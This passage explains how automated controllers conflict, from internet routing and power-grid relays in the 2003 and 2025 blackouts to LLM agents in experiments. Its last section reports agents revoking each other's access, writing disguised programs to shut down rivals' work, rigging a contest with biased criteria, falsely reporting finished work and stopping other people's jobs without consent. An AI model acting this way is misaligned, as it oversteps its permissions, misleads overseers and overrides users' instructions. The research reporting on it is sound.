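The bad gadget cannot satisfy these conditions. If D is a customer of A, B and C, their direct routes to D are all customer routes. A may then rank the route through B higher only if B is also its customer. For the same reason, C must be a customer of B, and A a customer of C, which makes A an indirect provider to itself. If D is a provider to all three, B may announce its route to D only to its customers, so A must be a customer of B to hear that route. B must similarly be a customer of C, and C a customer of A, which makes A an indirect customer of itself. If D is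 a customer of some and a provider to others, at least one pair of neighbours would have to be customers of each other.

The general proof works up the hierarchy and then down. It starts at the network that holds the destination and moves from customers to providers. By the time the proof reaches a network, all of that network's customers have chosen their final routes. If the network has any customer routes, it chooses the best one, and no later offer from a peer or provider can outrank that route.

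The proof then moves down from providers to customers, covering the networks that found no customer route. Their providers have already settled, and a peer either has a settled customer route to offer or is not allowed to announce its route to them. Each network can therefore make a final choice on this second pass.

Routers do not have to act in this order. Gao and Rexford proved that they reach the same stable state from any starting point, as long as every router continues to process updates. The guarantee still holds after any link or network fails, so a failure like the one in "Surprise" cannot start an oscillation. But it requires routers to compare all routes by the same criteria. BGP lets a network suggest which of several links its neighbour should use, and some routers compare these suggestions only between routes from the same neighbour. This can cause oscillation by itself.

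Checking the hierarchy is much easier than checking everyone's preferences. A registry would need to list only who provides access to whom, and a computer can search that list for circles in time proportional to its size. In spring 2001 the internet had at least 11,500 networks and 30,000 connections between them, few enough to repeat the search whenever a contract changed.

Real contracts do not always fit the two categories. *Stable Policy Routing with Provider Independence* (Feamster, Johari and Balakrishnan, 2005) describes a case from 2001 in which the provider PSINet stopped exchanging traffic directly with another provider, AboveNet. AboveNet then bought access through a third provider, Verio, but only to PSINet's customers. Since this made AboveNet a customer of Verio, the rules would have required Verio to prefer AboveNet's routes when sending traffic to AboveNet's own customers,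 even though the contract covered only traffic going the other way.

Feamster and colleagues also examined how much freedom operators could keep without a shared hierarchy. They assumed that each network ranks routes independently and may hide any route from any neighbour. They proved that stability is then guaranteed essentially only if networks rank routes by length, possibly giving some links more weight than others. Routers could do this by comparing path lengths before applying the operator's preference, but an operator could then no longer choose a longer path because it was cheaper.

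## Power grid relays and generator controls

Grid operators have far less control over the path electricity takes than network operators have over internet traffic, because current spreads across every line that connects power stations to customers. Most of the automatic devices that protect lines and generators measure conditions only at their own location. In 2003 and 2025, these devices helped turn local problems into blackouts that each left about 50 million people without power.

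### How a relay locates a fault

A protective relay monitors a power line for faults, which are short circuits such as those caused by a tree touching the line. When it detects one, it opens a switch called a circuit breaker, and engineers say the line has tripped. Relays have to act fast because the current in a short circuit can destroy equipment.

A distance relay also estimates how far away the fault is. It divides the voltage at its end of the line by the current, which gives the impedance in ohms. Each kilometre of line adds about the same impedance, while the short circuit itself adds very little. On a line with 0.35 ohms per kilometre, a reading of 105,000 volts and 5,000 amperes gives 21 ohms, so the fault is about 60 kilometres away.

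Suppose one line runs 100 kilometres from substation A to substation B, and a second line of the same length continues to substation C. The relay at A might have these settings:

| Zone | What it covers | Impedance limit | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 80 km of its own line | 28 ohms | None |
| 2 | All of its own line and the start of the next | 42 ohms | 0.4 seconds |
| 3 | Both lines, with a margin | 90 ohms | 1.5 seconds |

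Zone 1 stops short of substation B because a small measuring error could otherwise make the relay trip its own line for a fault on the next one.

A fault 50 kilometres beyond B lies in zone 1 of the relay at B, which disconnects the second line in about a tenth of a second. The relay at A measures 52.5 ohms, which is in its zone 3, and starts its delay. The fault is gone before the delay ends, so the first line stays in service. If the breaker at B sticks, the relay at A opens its own breaker after 1.5 seconds. The different delays let the nearest relay act first without messages between the two.

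### When an overload looks like a fault

Heavy current and low voltage both reduce the measured impedance, even on a line without a fault. The next table assumes a line that can carry 1,400 amperes for hours and has a normal voltage to ground of 200,000 volts, about the same as on the 345-kilovolt lines common in the American Midwest.

| Condition | Voltage | Current | Impedance | Inside zone 3 (90 ohms)? |
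|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal load | 200,000 V | 1,000 A | 200 ohms | No |
| Low voltage | 170,000 V | 1,000 A | 170 ohms | No |
| Overload | 200,000 V | 2,000 A | 100 ohms | No |
| Overload and low voltage | 170,000 V | 2,000 A | 85 ohms | Yes |
| Short circuit at substation C | 140,000 V | 2,000 A | 70 ohms | Yes |

Overload and low voltage tend to occur together. If customers keep drawing the same power P while the voltage V falls, the current has to rise to P/V, so the impedance becomes:

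V / (P/V) = V² / P

A 15% drop in voltage therefore reduces the impedance by 28%.

The delay gives a nearer relay time to remove a fault, but no relay removes an overload in that time, so the line trips after 1.5 seconds. Many relays also compare the timing of the voltage and current waves, which normally differs between a loaded line and a short circuit. Large flows of reactive power, which moves back and forth between equipment without delivering energy, make a loaded line harder to tell apart from a short circuit.

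### The blackout of 14 August 2003

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces the start of the blackout to northern Ohio. From 3:05 pm Eastern time, the electricity company FirstEnergy lost three 345-kilovolt lines when they touched untrimmed trees while carrying less than their rated load. The company's control-room computers were failing at the time. The current shifted to other lines, and many smaller lines in the area failed over the next hour.

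At 4:05:57 pm the Sammis–Star line tripped on its zone 3 setting, although there was no fault. The line was carrying more than its emergency rating at low voltage, and its reactive power flow was almost ten times as high as earlier in the day. According to the task force, the relay could no longer distinguish this load from a distant short circuit and "operated as it was designed to do".

Over the next five minutes, another 13 important lines tripped on zone 3 settings or on zone 2 settings that worked the same way. Some zone 2 relays in Michigan reached more than twice the length of their own lines and had no deliberate delay. Each trip left fewer lines to carry the power that Cleveland, Toledo and Detroit were still using.

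| Time | Line | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 4:05:57 | Sammis–Star | Cut the last 345-kilovolt path from southeastern to northern Ohio |
| 4:09:06 | East Lima–Fostoria Central | Flow from Michigan to northern Ohio jumped from 200 to 2,300 megawatts |
| 4:10:36 to 4:10:37 | Three lines in southern Michigan | Cut paths that supplied Detroit from the west |
| 4:10:38.6 | Perry–Ashtabula–Erie West | Cut northern Ohio off from Pennsylvania |

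After the last of these trips, the only major route left to the three cities ran from Ontario through Detroit. Power surged around Lake Erie through Pennsylvania, New York and Ontario, and the flow from Ontario into Michigan peaked at 3,700 megawatts. Relays on the lines between Pennsylvania and New York treated the surge as a fault and tripped those lines too. Within three minutes, thousands of automatic actions had left much of the northeastern United States and Ontario without power.

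The task force concluded that the zone 2 and 3 relays "greatly expanded and accelerated" the spread of the blackout but did not cause it. If the relays had not tripped the overloaded lines, the lines might have stayed in service for 20 to 30 minutes before they heated up and sagged into something. One smaller line in Ohio had lasted 20 minutes at 160–180% of its normal rating. The investigators thought an extra 15 minutes to an hour could have let operators notice the problem and disconnect some customers on purpose.

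Extra time would not have guaranteed this. FirstEnergy's operators had not cut enough demand in the hour since their first major line failed. Automatic disconnection might have been more reliable. The investigators' model suggested that if northeastern Ohio had installed equipment to disconnect customers at low voltage, it might have acted by the time the East Lima line tripped and prevented later overloads.

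### Relay settings after 2003

In 2010 US regulators approved a reliability standard, PRC-023, that limits how far such relays may reach. Under its most general option, a relay must not trip a line that carries up to 150% of its highest seasonal rating, usually the rating for about four hours, even if the voltage has dropped to 85% of normal. For the line in the example, this means 2,100 amperes at 170,000 volts:

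170,000 / 2,100 = 81 ohms

If engineers reduce the zone 3 limit from 90 to 80 ohms, the relay no longer trips during the 85-ohm overload but still detects the 70-ohm short circuit at C. But if the second line were 150 kilometres long, a short circuit at its far end would measure 87.5 ohms, beyond the new limit. Engineers would then need another form of backup, or a relay that makes better use of the timing of the waves. Before the blackout, many regions in the United States and Canada had already stopped using zone 3 on lines of 230 kilovolts and above.

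There are good reasons to trip early. An overheated line can sag within reach of people or lose strength permanently, and a large transformer can take months to replace. If a breaker sticks during a real fault, a remote relay may be the only device left to cut the current.

Tripping can also contain a disturbance. The 2003 blackout stopped spreading partly because line trips separated the northeast from the rest of the eastern grid. Most of New England split off with enough generation for its own customers and kept its power. Dense networks of high-voltage lines farther south and west absorbed the surges, and the disturbance also weakened with distance. A ban on early trips could therefore let a disturbance reach areas that a timely separation would have protected.

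### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

In Spain, disconnections spread because voltage was too high. *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, calls this the first blackout of its kind. Its panel of 49 experts found no single cause.

Grid voltage depends largely on reactive power, rising when equipment produces it and falling when equipment absorbs it. Bialek explains in *Iberian blackout* that a power line produces a nearly constant amount of reactive power but absorbs more as its current increases, so a lightly loaded line tends to raise the voltage.

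Half an hour before the blackout, power flows in the Iberian grid began to oscillate. The first episode, from 12:03 to 12:08, came from the electronic controls of a generating plant. In the second, from 12:19 to 12:22, Spain and Portugal swung against the eastern end of the European grid. Operators reconnected ten high-voltage lines and reduced exports to France. Both measures calmed the oscillations, but they also left less current on each line, so the voltage rose, though it stayed within the permitted range at first.

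Operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors, devices that absorb reactive power, because the voltage had dipped during the oscillations. At 12:32 only about 58% of the country's reactor capacity was connected. Staff had to switch reactors by hand, and the voltage then rose too fast for them to connect the rest.

Large wind and solar plants sped up the voltage rise. Spanish rules required them to absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. Between 12:32:00 and 12:32:48, these plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, calculate that this cut their absorption by about 100 megavars, the unit of reactive power. Smaller wind and solar plants also reduced output or disconnected, some for unknown reasons.

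At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected because of high voltage. The plants connected through it had been supplying 355 megawatts and absorbing 165 megavars. Losing that absorption raised the voltage elsewhere, and plants near Badajoz supplying 727 megawatts disconnected 19 seconds later. Another 928 megawatts of generation disconnected within about two seconds.

With generators gone, demand exceeded supply and the grid's frequency fell. At 12:33:19, automatic load shedding in Spain and Portugal began disconnecting customers to restore the balance. But many of those customers' machines had been absorbing reactive power, and disconnecting them also reduced the current on the lines. As Bialek describes it, the voltage rose further and more generators tripped.

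| Action | Manual or automatic | Purpose | Effect on voltage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnecting lines and reducing exports | Manual | Calm oscillations | Raised it |
| Disconnecting shunt reactors | Manual | Correct low voltage during oscillations | Raised it |
| Reducing reactive absorption with output | Automatic | Keep a fixed proportion | Raised it |
| Disconnecting generators | Automatic | Protect equipment | Raised it |
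| Disconnecting customers | Automatic | Stop the fall in frequency | Raised it |

By 12:33:24 the last link to France had disconnected and the peninsula's grid had collapsed. The load shedding worked as designed, but it may have made little difference, since Iberia was already losing synchronism with the rest of Europe when the shedding began.

### Small margins and fast trips

Whether one disconnection leads to another depends on how close other plants are to their voltage limits. Suppose three plants would disconnect at voltage rises of 2, 5 and 8 kilovolts respectively, and each loss of a plant raises the voltage by 3 kilovolts. If a fourth plant disconnects, the voltage rises by 3 kilovolts and the first plant disconnects. The total rise is then 6, which disconnects the second, and then 9, which disconnects the third. If the first plant's limit were a rise of 4 kilovolts, no other plant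 would disconnect after the fourth.

Spain's voltage margins were unusually small. Its rules allowed the 400-kilovolt grid to reach 435 kilovolts at times, while generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age. According to POWER Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, some plants were set to disconnect at lower voltages than the rules allowed, and some disconnected instantly rather than waiting for a brief peak to pass.

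The voltage at a plant can also be too high while the main grid looks normal. A transformer usually connects the two, and its ratio may have been set when the grid voltage was lower. Suppose a plant disconnects at 110% of its normal voltage. If its transformer gives the plant its normal voltage when the grid is at 400 kilovolts, the plant disconnects when the grid reaches 440. If it does so at 385 kilovolts, the plant disconnects when the grid reaches 423.5, well below Spain's limit. Many transformers can adjust their ratio automatically, but they typically wait 30 to 120 seconds before each step.

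The panel recommended that Spain keep to the usual European maximum of 420 kilovolts, which would leave a margin of at least 15 kilovolts before a generator may disconnect. That limit alone would not have prevented the Granada trip, because the grid there was at 417.9 kilovolts just before it. The panel therefore also wanted grid operators to check the plants' protection settings.

Manual control was too slow for the last 38 seconds, according to the final report as cited by Albustami and Taha. To speed up the response, the panel also recommended switching reactors automatically and having wind and solar plants adjust their reactive power to the voltage. Portugal already required such plants to help control voltage, and Bialek observes that the country had no voltage problem of its own before the collapse in Spain brought down Portugal's grid.

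Spain's conventional power stations had also performed poorly, with several delivering the required reactive power less than 75% of the time. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the panel's finding that Iberia would have lost synchronism with the European grid even with much more spinning machinery, which slows changes in frequency.

Albustami and Taha propose checking for such chains in advance. Their program calculates how much a possible event would raise the voltage at each plant's relay and compares that rise with the margin left before the relay trips. In simulations, including one that reproduced the mechanism of the Iberian blackout, the program flagged every event that led to a second trip within the period it examined. Using it on a real grid would require data that operators often lack, such as the voltage inside a plant and the setting of its relay.

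### Data centres that counted faults

Customers' equipment can also disconnect to protect itself. On 10 July 2024, data centres in northern Virginia suddenly stopped drawing about 1,500 megawatts from the grid. *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, published by NERC, which writes reliability standards for the North American grid, attributes most of the drop to the interaction of two automatic systems.

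One was automatic reclosing, which reconnects a line after a trip to test whether the fault has gone. Most faults on power lines are temporary, such as those caused by lightning, so customers usually get the line back within seconds. But that evening, a failed lightning arrester had caused a permanent fault on a 230-kilovolt line. The equipment tried to reconnect the line three times at each end, and the first attempts at the two ends were simultaneous. Together with the original fault, this caused six short circuits in 82 seconds. Relays cleared each one correctly in 42 to 66 milliseconds, but each time the local voltage dropped to between 25% and 40% of normal.

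The other system belonged to the data centres, which have batteries that take over during a voltage dip. Many data centres return to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers. Some also count the dips and switch to backup power after a set number, typically three within a minute, then stay on it until someone reconnects them manually. This is reasonable if repeated dips mean the grid is failing, because batteries last only a short time and generators need time to start.

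| Voltage dip | Time since the first | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 seconds | Original fault |
| 2 | 0.5 seconds | First attempt, both ends |
| 3 | 15.9 seconds | Second attempt, one end |
| 4 | 21.3 seconds | Second attempt, other end |
| 5 | 76.2 seconds | Third attempt, one end |
| 6 | 81.7 seconds | Third attempt, other end |

About 1,260 megawatts of load disconnected at the third dip and did not return for hours. The data centres had counted one broken part as three disturbances, much as routers with damping counted one failed route as several flaps. Bauer (2025) reports in *Data Center Event* that about 60 separate connections lost load, the largest of them 85 megawatts. Losing any single data centre would not have mattered much, but their similar settings made them disconnect together.

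The grid withstood the disturbance, with frequency rising from 60 to 60.047 hertz. Voltage rose to 7% above normal, so operators disconnected equipment that was supporting it. NERC advised grid companies to consider customers whose equipment counts voltage dips when they configure reclosing. A single reclosing attempt at both ends of the line would have caused only two dips, too few to trigger the typical counter. But a temporary fault that slightly outlasted that attempt would then keep the line out of service until someone reconnected it.

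A larger event followed on 22 July 2026. *PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event*, published in PJM Inside Lines by the regional grid operator, reports that after a fault on one line, data centres using 2,970 megawatts switched to backup power. This raised the grid voltage, and other data centres using 1,099 megawatts disconnected in response. PJM put the total drop in demand at about 3,800 megawatts. As in Spain, high voltage led to further disconnections, but the loss of demand also raised the frequency, which operators could correct by reducing generation.

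In November 2026 PJM asked the federal regulator to approve rules that would keep large computing sites connected through ordinary disturbances. The rules would apply to sites of 50 megawatts or more from 16 January 2027, and existing sites would have at least a year to comply (PJM Inside Lines, *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability*, 2026). NERC submitted a separate proposal the same month (Patel, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, 2026). Such rules shift some risk back to the data centres, whose equipment has to tolerate dips it could previously avoid.

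### How generators share a correction

Grid controllers can also correct the same error without exchanging messages, because frequency is nearly the same everywhere in a connected grid under normal conditions. If demand exceeds generation, the generators slow down and the frequency falls. Each generator's controller can measure this locally and increase the generator's output.

Suppose two generators supply an isolated grid that should run at 60 hertz. The larger has a capacity of 400 megawatts and produces 240, while the smaller has a capacity of 200 and produces 120. Demand then rises by 60 megawatts, to 420.

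If both controllers keep adjusting until the frequency is exactly 60 hertz, nothing determines how they share the increase. They could produce 280 and 140 megawatts, or 400 and 20, and neither would measure an error. In practice, their sensors also differ slightly. If the larger generator's sensor reads 0.01 hertz too high, its controller aims for a true frequency of 59.99 hertz while the other aims for 60.00. When the frequency is between those values, the larger generator reduces its output and the smaller one increases its output.

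If each generator changes its output by 1 megawatt a second for every 0.01 hertz of error, the two move in opposite directions at half a megawatt a second. If they start at 280 and 140 megawatts, the smaller generator reaches its maximum of 200 after two minutes. This is the same conflict as between the heater and the cooler, caused by a measuring error too small for any customer to notice.

Droop control avoids it by letting each generator accept a slightly lower frequency as its output rises. With a typical droop of 5%, a frequency drop of 5%, or 3 hertz, would take a generator from zero to full output. For a smaller drop:

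extra output = capacity × drop / 3

The two generators have to supply 60 megawatts between them, so:

60 = (400 + 200) × drop / 3

The frequency drops by 0.3 hertz. The larger generator adds 400 × 0.3 / 3 = 40 megawatts and the smaller adds 20, so each contributes in proportion to its capacity.

| Control method | Larger generator | Smaller generator | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before demand rises | 240 MW | 120 MW | 60.00 Hz |
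| Droop, accurate sensors | 280 MW | 140 MW | 59.70 Hz |
| Droop, one sensor 0.01 Hz too high | 279.6 MW | 140.4 MW | 59.69 Hz |
| Both aim for exactly 60 Hz, same sensor error | 220 MW | 200 MW | 59.99 Hz |

With droop, the sensor error moves less than half a megawatt from one generator to the other, and then the outputs settle.

The drawback is that the frequency stays below its target. In a large grid the difference is small because thousands of generators respond, which is why losing 1,500 megawatts of demand in Virginia moved the frequency by less than 0.05 hertz. A slower central controller then adjusts the generators' output targets to bring the frequency back to 60 hertz. Only this controller accumulates the remaining error over time, as in the solution for the two motors on one shaft. After the July 2026 event, PJM brought the imbalance back within its limit in nine minutes.

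A smaller droop keeps the frequency closer to 60 hertz but makes each generator react more strongly. At 1%, the same rise in demand would lower the frequency by only about 0.06 hertz, but the sensor error would shift 2.2 megawatts between the generators instead of 0.4. The gain would also be five times as high, which brings the system closer to oscillation if the generators respond with a delay.

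Droop can also control voltage, but voltage varies from place to place, so distant generators do not all measure the same error. Droop can also share a correction only among generators with spare capacity. If the smaller generator is already at full output when demand rises, the larger one must supply all 60 megawatts, and the frequency falls by 0.45 hertz instead of 0.3.

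## How LLM agents behave when their tasks collide

Engineers can calculate how two generators with droop control will share a rise in demand, because each responds to a given frequency in a fixed way. They can't calculate how LLM agents will behave, because agents respond to text and may respond differently to the same text each time. Researchers therefore study conflicts between agents mainly by experiment.

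### How agents differ from older controllers

An agent may think for minutes between reading a file and editing it, which makes it more likely that the file changes in the meantime. Suppose other agents change a file at random moments, once an hour on average. A controller that reads and writes within 50 milliseconds has about a 1 in 72,000 chance of working from an outdated version. The chance is about 10% for an agent that takes six minutes and 39% for one that takes half an hour.

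Slow decisions also give people more time to notice a conflict. But this advantage disappears if an agent writes a program to act for it, because the program can run many times a second. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), from Claude's developer Anthropic, describes agents that flooded a shared job queue this way.

Agents can use far more information than older controllers. Neither KEDA nor ArgoCD could find out why the other kept changing the number of Pods, but an agent could look up who made the change, read the configuration files and ask an engineer which number was right.

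Agents also read what other agents have written, including their mistakes. Kozobarich, in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, observed the AI Village, a long-running experiment in which 27 agents share goals and a group chat. Each agent decides what to add to its memory file after every 40 actions, and condenses the file when it gets too long. After repeated summaries, a tentative conclusion, such as that someone has fixed a problem, can lose its caveats, and other agents may then build on it. In one case, agents spent a day searching for a document that did not exist and treated the organisers' correction as an attempt to deceive them.

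An agent can also reason about why another party made a change. This lets agents negotiate, but a wrong guess can make a conflict worse. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) lists wrong assumptions about other agents' knowledge, goals or behaviour among six ways groups of agents can fail, even if one organisation controls them all.

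The same agent may settle a conflict in one run and escalate it in the next, so a single successful test proves little. Yet copies of one model behave much more alike than people do. When Anthropic started 30 such agents on a programming project at the same time, 18 chose the same name for their code branch. Similar agents may understand each other more easily, but they are also likely to try to use the same resource or make the same mistake.

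*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested a simple way to make copies behave differently by putting a different random number in each agent's instructions. Each of nine agents could request resource A, request resource B or wait. The group could finish all eight of its jobs only if at least six agents chose A and at least two chose B. More groups managed this when the agents had different numbers. In one set of runs, nine of 24 groups did. The total number of requests for A hardly changed, but the requests were spread better across the groups.

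### Three agents and three programming languages

In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which three agents had goals as incompatible as those of the heater and the cooler. All three used the same model, and each worked on its own virtual machine. A fourth machine held a service's backend, written in Python. Each agent had to move this backend to a different language, such as Rust, Go or TypeScript. Anthropic did not tell the agents about one another. It observed them for four hours and ran the experiment 120 times per model.

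Every model Anthropic tested quickly began treating the other agents' interference as deliberate. Unlike KEDA and ArgoCD, these agents could invent new ways to override one another. They cut off one another's access, wrote programs that kept shutting down the others' work, and disguised some of these programs.

Anthropic sorted the results into four outcomes:

| Outcome | How the run ended |
|---|---|
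| Force | One agent shut the others out, for example by revoking their access |
| Withdrawal | All but one agent refused to take further part |
| Truce | All the agents agreed to a solution, such as standing down |
| No settlement | The conflict was still going on after four hours |

Most runs with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement. With Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 runs ended in a truce. In many of the runs that ended well, the agents left messages explaining that their instructions conflicted. They apologised, removed their harmful programs and asked for a person to step in.

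Some runs with Mythos 5 and the related model Mythos Preview ended in a truce only after one agent had locked the others out and then reversed the lockout. On a real system, even a temporary lockout could interrupt other work. Anthropic concluded that more capable models do not necessarily coordinate better and can take forceful action faster.

Some truces also settled questions that the agents' users might have wanted to decide. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which language made the program perform best. In one, the agent responsible for Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but would probably favour Rust. The other two agents accepted the result and abandoned their own tasks, so the conflict ended with two of the three instructions unfulfilled.

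### How far the experiment represents real use

Anthropic made the instructions contradictory on purpose, so the experiment cannot show how often such conflicts occur. The company says a behaviour it saw in real deployment inspired the design. Contradictory instructions can also arise by accident, as they did with KEDA and ArgoCD, particularly if two teams do not know about each other's agents.

The agents also had enough control over the shared machine to lock one another out, and no one intervened for four hours. In a company that gives each agent only the permissions it needs, one agent might still overwrite another's work but could not revoke the other's access. A person might also notice the conflict sooner. Both would limit the damage, but the agents' instructions would still conflict.

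In other respects the experiment may have been easier than real use. All three agents ran on the same model, which may have helped them reach an agreement. Agents from different companies might respond differently to an offer of a truce. A post on the forum LessWrong, *patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, raises the possibility that Anthropic deliberately trained Mythos 5 to cooperate. If so, truces could be less common in situations unlike those in its training.

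Even at the rate in the experiment, a company whose agents ran into 100 such conflicts could expect about two to end some other way. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson warns that training could make agents push so hard to finish their tasks that smaller mistakes in their instructions lead to conflict.

### Compatible tasks in one codebase

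Agents can also spoil each other's work even when their tasks are compatible. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 652 tasks based on 12 open-source programming libraries. In each task, two agents start from the same version of a program and add different features. They work in separate copies and cannot see each other's code, but can exchange messages at any time.

At the end, the test software merges the two sets of changes and runs the tests for both features. The pair succeeds only if the changes merge and all the tests pass. The researchers had written a joint solution for each set of features, so they knew success was possible. They also had a small language model resolve trivial merge conflicts, so that formatting differences would not count as failures.

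Pairs of agents using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in only about 25% of the tasks. A single agent that had to add both features succeeded about twice as often.

Khatua and colleagues also tried larger groups on 46 tasks. Success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline would be expected even without interference if each added agent brought another feature that had to work. But if each feature succeeded or failed independently, the two-agent rate would imply 57% for three agents and 47% for four, well above the actual rates.

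Agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, which reduced merge conflicts but did not significantly improve success. When an agent sent a plan in its first turn, 29.4% of runs had conflicts, compared with 51.5% otherwise. But agreeing on who will edit which lines does not ensure that the finished code works. In one case, two agents successfully divided the lines but never discussed which values their code should use.

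The researchers read through 50 failed runs to find the underlying causes:

| Cause | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| An agent ignored work that its partner had clearly described | 42% |
| An agent did not do what it had promised | 32% |
| The agents communicated poorly, for example by leaving questions unanswered | 26% |

In one run, an agent promised to add a check at certain lines and later reported that it had. The check was missing from the merged program. The other agent had relied on the report because it had no access to the first agent's copy of the code.

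The comparison somewhat favours the single agent, which could test both features together before it finished. Programmers would normally repair their code after a merge, but the pairs had no chance to do so. The models date from late 2025, so the success rates are weak evidence of how newer models would perform.

### Overlapping changes on GitHub

Many agents already work on the same projects on GitHub, a website where programmers store and review code. An agent usually submits its work as a pull request, a proposed change that someone can accept or reject. Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026), in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, examined 33,596 pull requests from five agent products across 2,807 projects. In 40.2% of the projects, at least two agents' requests were open at the same time.

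Xu and colleagues then tried to merge one overlapping pair of requests from each of 747 projects, and could test 716 of the pairs. The changes conflicted in 19.8% of pairs from the same product and 41.7% of pairs from different products. About 27% of the conflicts arose because one request changed a file that the other deleted. In another 15%, both requests created the same file with different contents.

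The higher rate for different products does not prove that mixing them causes conflicts. Only 122 projects had overlapping requests from different products, and those projects may have differed in other ways, such as how busy they were. The study also gives no comparable rate for human programmers.

In *AgenticFlict*, Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) checked 107,026 pull requests from coding agents against the main version of each project and found that 27.67% conflicted with it. The sample left out requests that people had already accepted, so the rate for all requests is probably lower. The conflicting change in the main version could also have come from a person rather than another agent. Larger changes conflicted more often, from about 10% of those with around two lines to nearly 30% of those with around 25.

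Git, the program that combines the changes, detects these conflicts before one change can overwrite the other, so they delay work but do not destroy it. Git does not detect problems such as one agent adding a call to a function that another has renamed, so neither study counts them.

### One agent per person or one for everyone

When agents work for different people, their tasks may be compatible but compete for the same money or time. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared a single agent that received everyone's requests with teams in which each person had their own agent. They created 77 scenarios around four shared resources and usually ran each 20 times per arrangement. The table shows the results for two Claude models in three of the four settings, with team members able to exchange messages.

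| Shared resource | What the percentage measures | Opus 5, single agent | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, single agent | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget for AI use | Value of finished jobs, relative to the best possible | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for software changes | Value of changes released, relative to the best possible | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | Urgent patients seen in time and displaced patients rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

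In the budget setting, researchers asked their agents to run jobs overnight. In one scenario, four researchers had 92 jobs that needed 288 million tokens, the units of text that language models process, but they could use only 100 million, so the agents had to work out which jobs mattered most. Teams that could not exchange messages reached only 7% of the best possible value with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5.

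Agents in large teams often did nothing, unlike the two heat pumps, which corrected too much. As teams grew from four to sixteen agents, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% for Sonnet 5 and from 82% to 25% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol.

Agents based on GPT and Qwen models stopped or reduced other people's jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run on average. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually had higher total scores than other runs of the same scenario, although the people whose jobs were stopped might have objected. As with Wikipedia's bots, the number of overrides alone does not show whether the group worked badly.

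The clinic was fully booked, so an agent with an urgent patient had to move a routine appointment. Many agents instead offered a later day, a place on the waiting list or advice. The agents then received new instructions to insist on a same-day visit, use information from other callers and book before ending the call. Success rose to 95.3% for Opus 5 teams and 91.8% for Sonnet 5 teams, higher than the rates for single agents in the table. Much of the teams' shortfall in this setting therefore seems to have come from how each agent handled its task, rather than from conflicts over the calendar.

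Opus 5 teams at the clinic succeeded more often without messages (81.0% of cases) than in matching runs with them (69.5%). Even without messages, the agents could share information through patients' notes and the calendar.

### Orders placed before the messages were read

The fourth setting involved group bookings and food orders in which one person in each group had a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. The single agent met this request about twice as often as the teams did. In 65–77% of team runs, depending on the model, at least one agent made an edit that went against the request.

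The agent that placed the order often had not read the request. In 94–99% of completed runs, the ordering agent had the request from the start or another agent sent it in time, but the request was in the text the ordering agent was working from in only 47–67% of completed runs. Orders respected the request 56–68% of the time when it was in that text and 19–36% of the time when it was missing. An agent missing the request was acting on outdated information, like the delayed Enactor at AWS.

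Paliskara and colleagues then reran failed cases with a rule in the ordering software that blocked checkout until the agent had read all its messages. With Opus 5, 73.1% of these reruns respected the request, compared with 45.5% of reruns without the rule. With Sonnet 5, the rates were 62.3% and 30.3%. Allowing only one lead agent to check out made almost no difference, because that agent could still order too early.

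A lead agent helped much more in the budget setting, where the problem was that no agent set priorities. Teams of every size did better with a lead. The remedy therefore has to match the cause of the failure, and two groups of agents may need different remedies even if both share a resource.

The researchers designed every scenario so that people's requests would compete, so the results do not show how often requests compete in practice. Claude models judged whether agents had obtained consent, and nobody checked those judgements against human ones, but the main scores came directly from records of the agents' actions. In real use, a single agent for everyone may not be possible, because people may use different companies' agents or want to keep their requests private.

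### Reports from real use

Detailed public accounts of agents undoing each other's work outside experiments are scarce. In *Fleet Interference*, the developer kody-w describes sharing a codebase with five agents that had made about 50,000 changes. On 28 March 2026, the developer downloaded the agents' latest changes while still editing some files. Git set the developer's edits aside and ran into conflicts when it tried to restore them. A file that had listed 136 agents ended up empty. In another incident, one of four parallel workers did nothing because its copy of the code lacked the list of assignments.

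This is one person's anecdote, and it mostly concerns clashes between the agents' work and the developer's own. As in the experiments, the programs could all work as intended and still lose data, but the anecdote does not show conflict between agents with incompatible tasks.

Existing collections of incidents do not fill the gap. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention. It rates how far the agents exceeded their task and how much they concealed, but does not record whether they conflicted with other agents. *Agents of Chaos* argues that existing safety tests are often too constrained and hard to relate to real deployments.

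Some conflicts probably go unnoticed, because when one agent overwrites another's change, it can look as if the second agent never finished its task. Companies may also have little reason to publish such incidents if they can restore the lost work.

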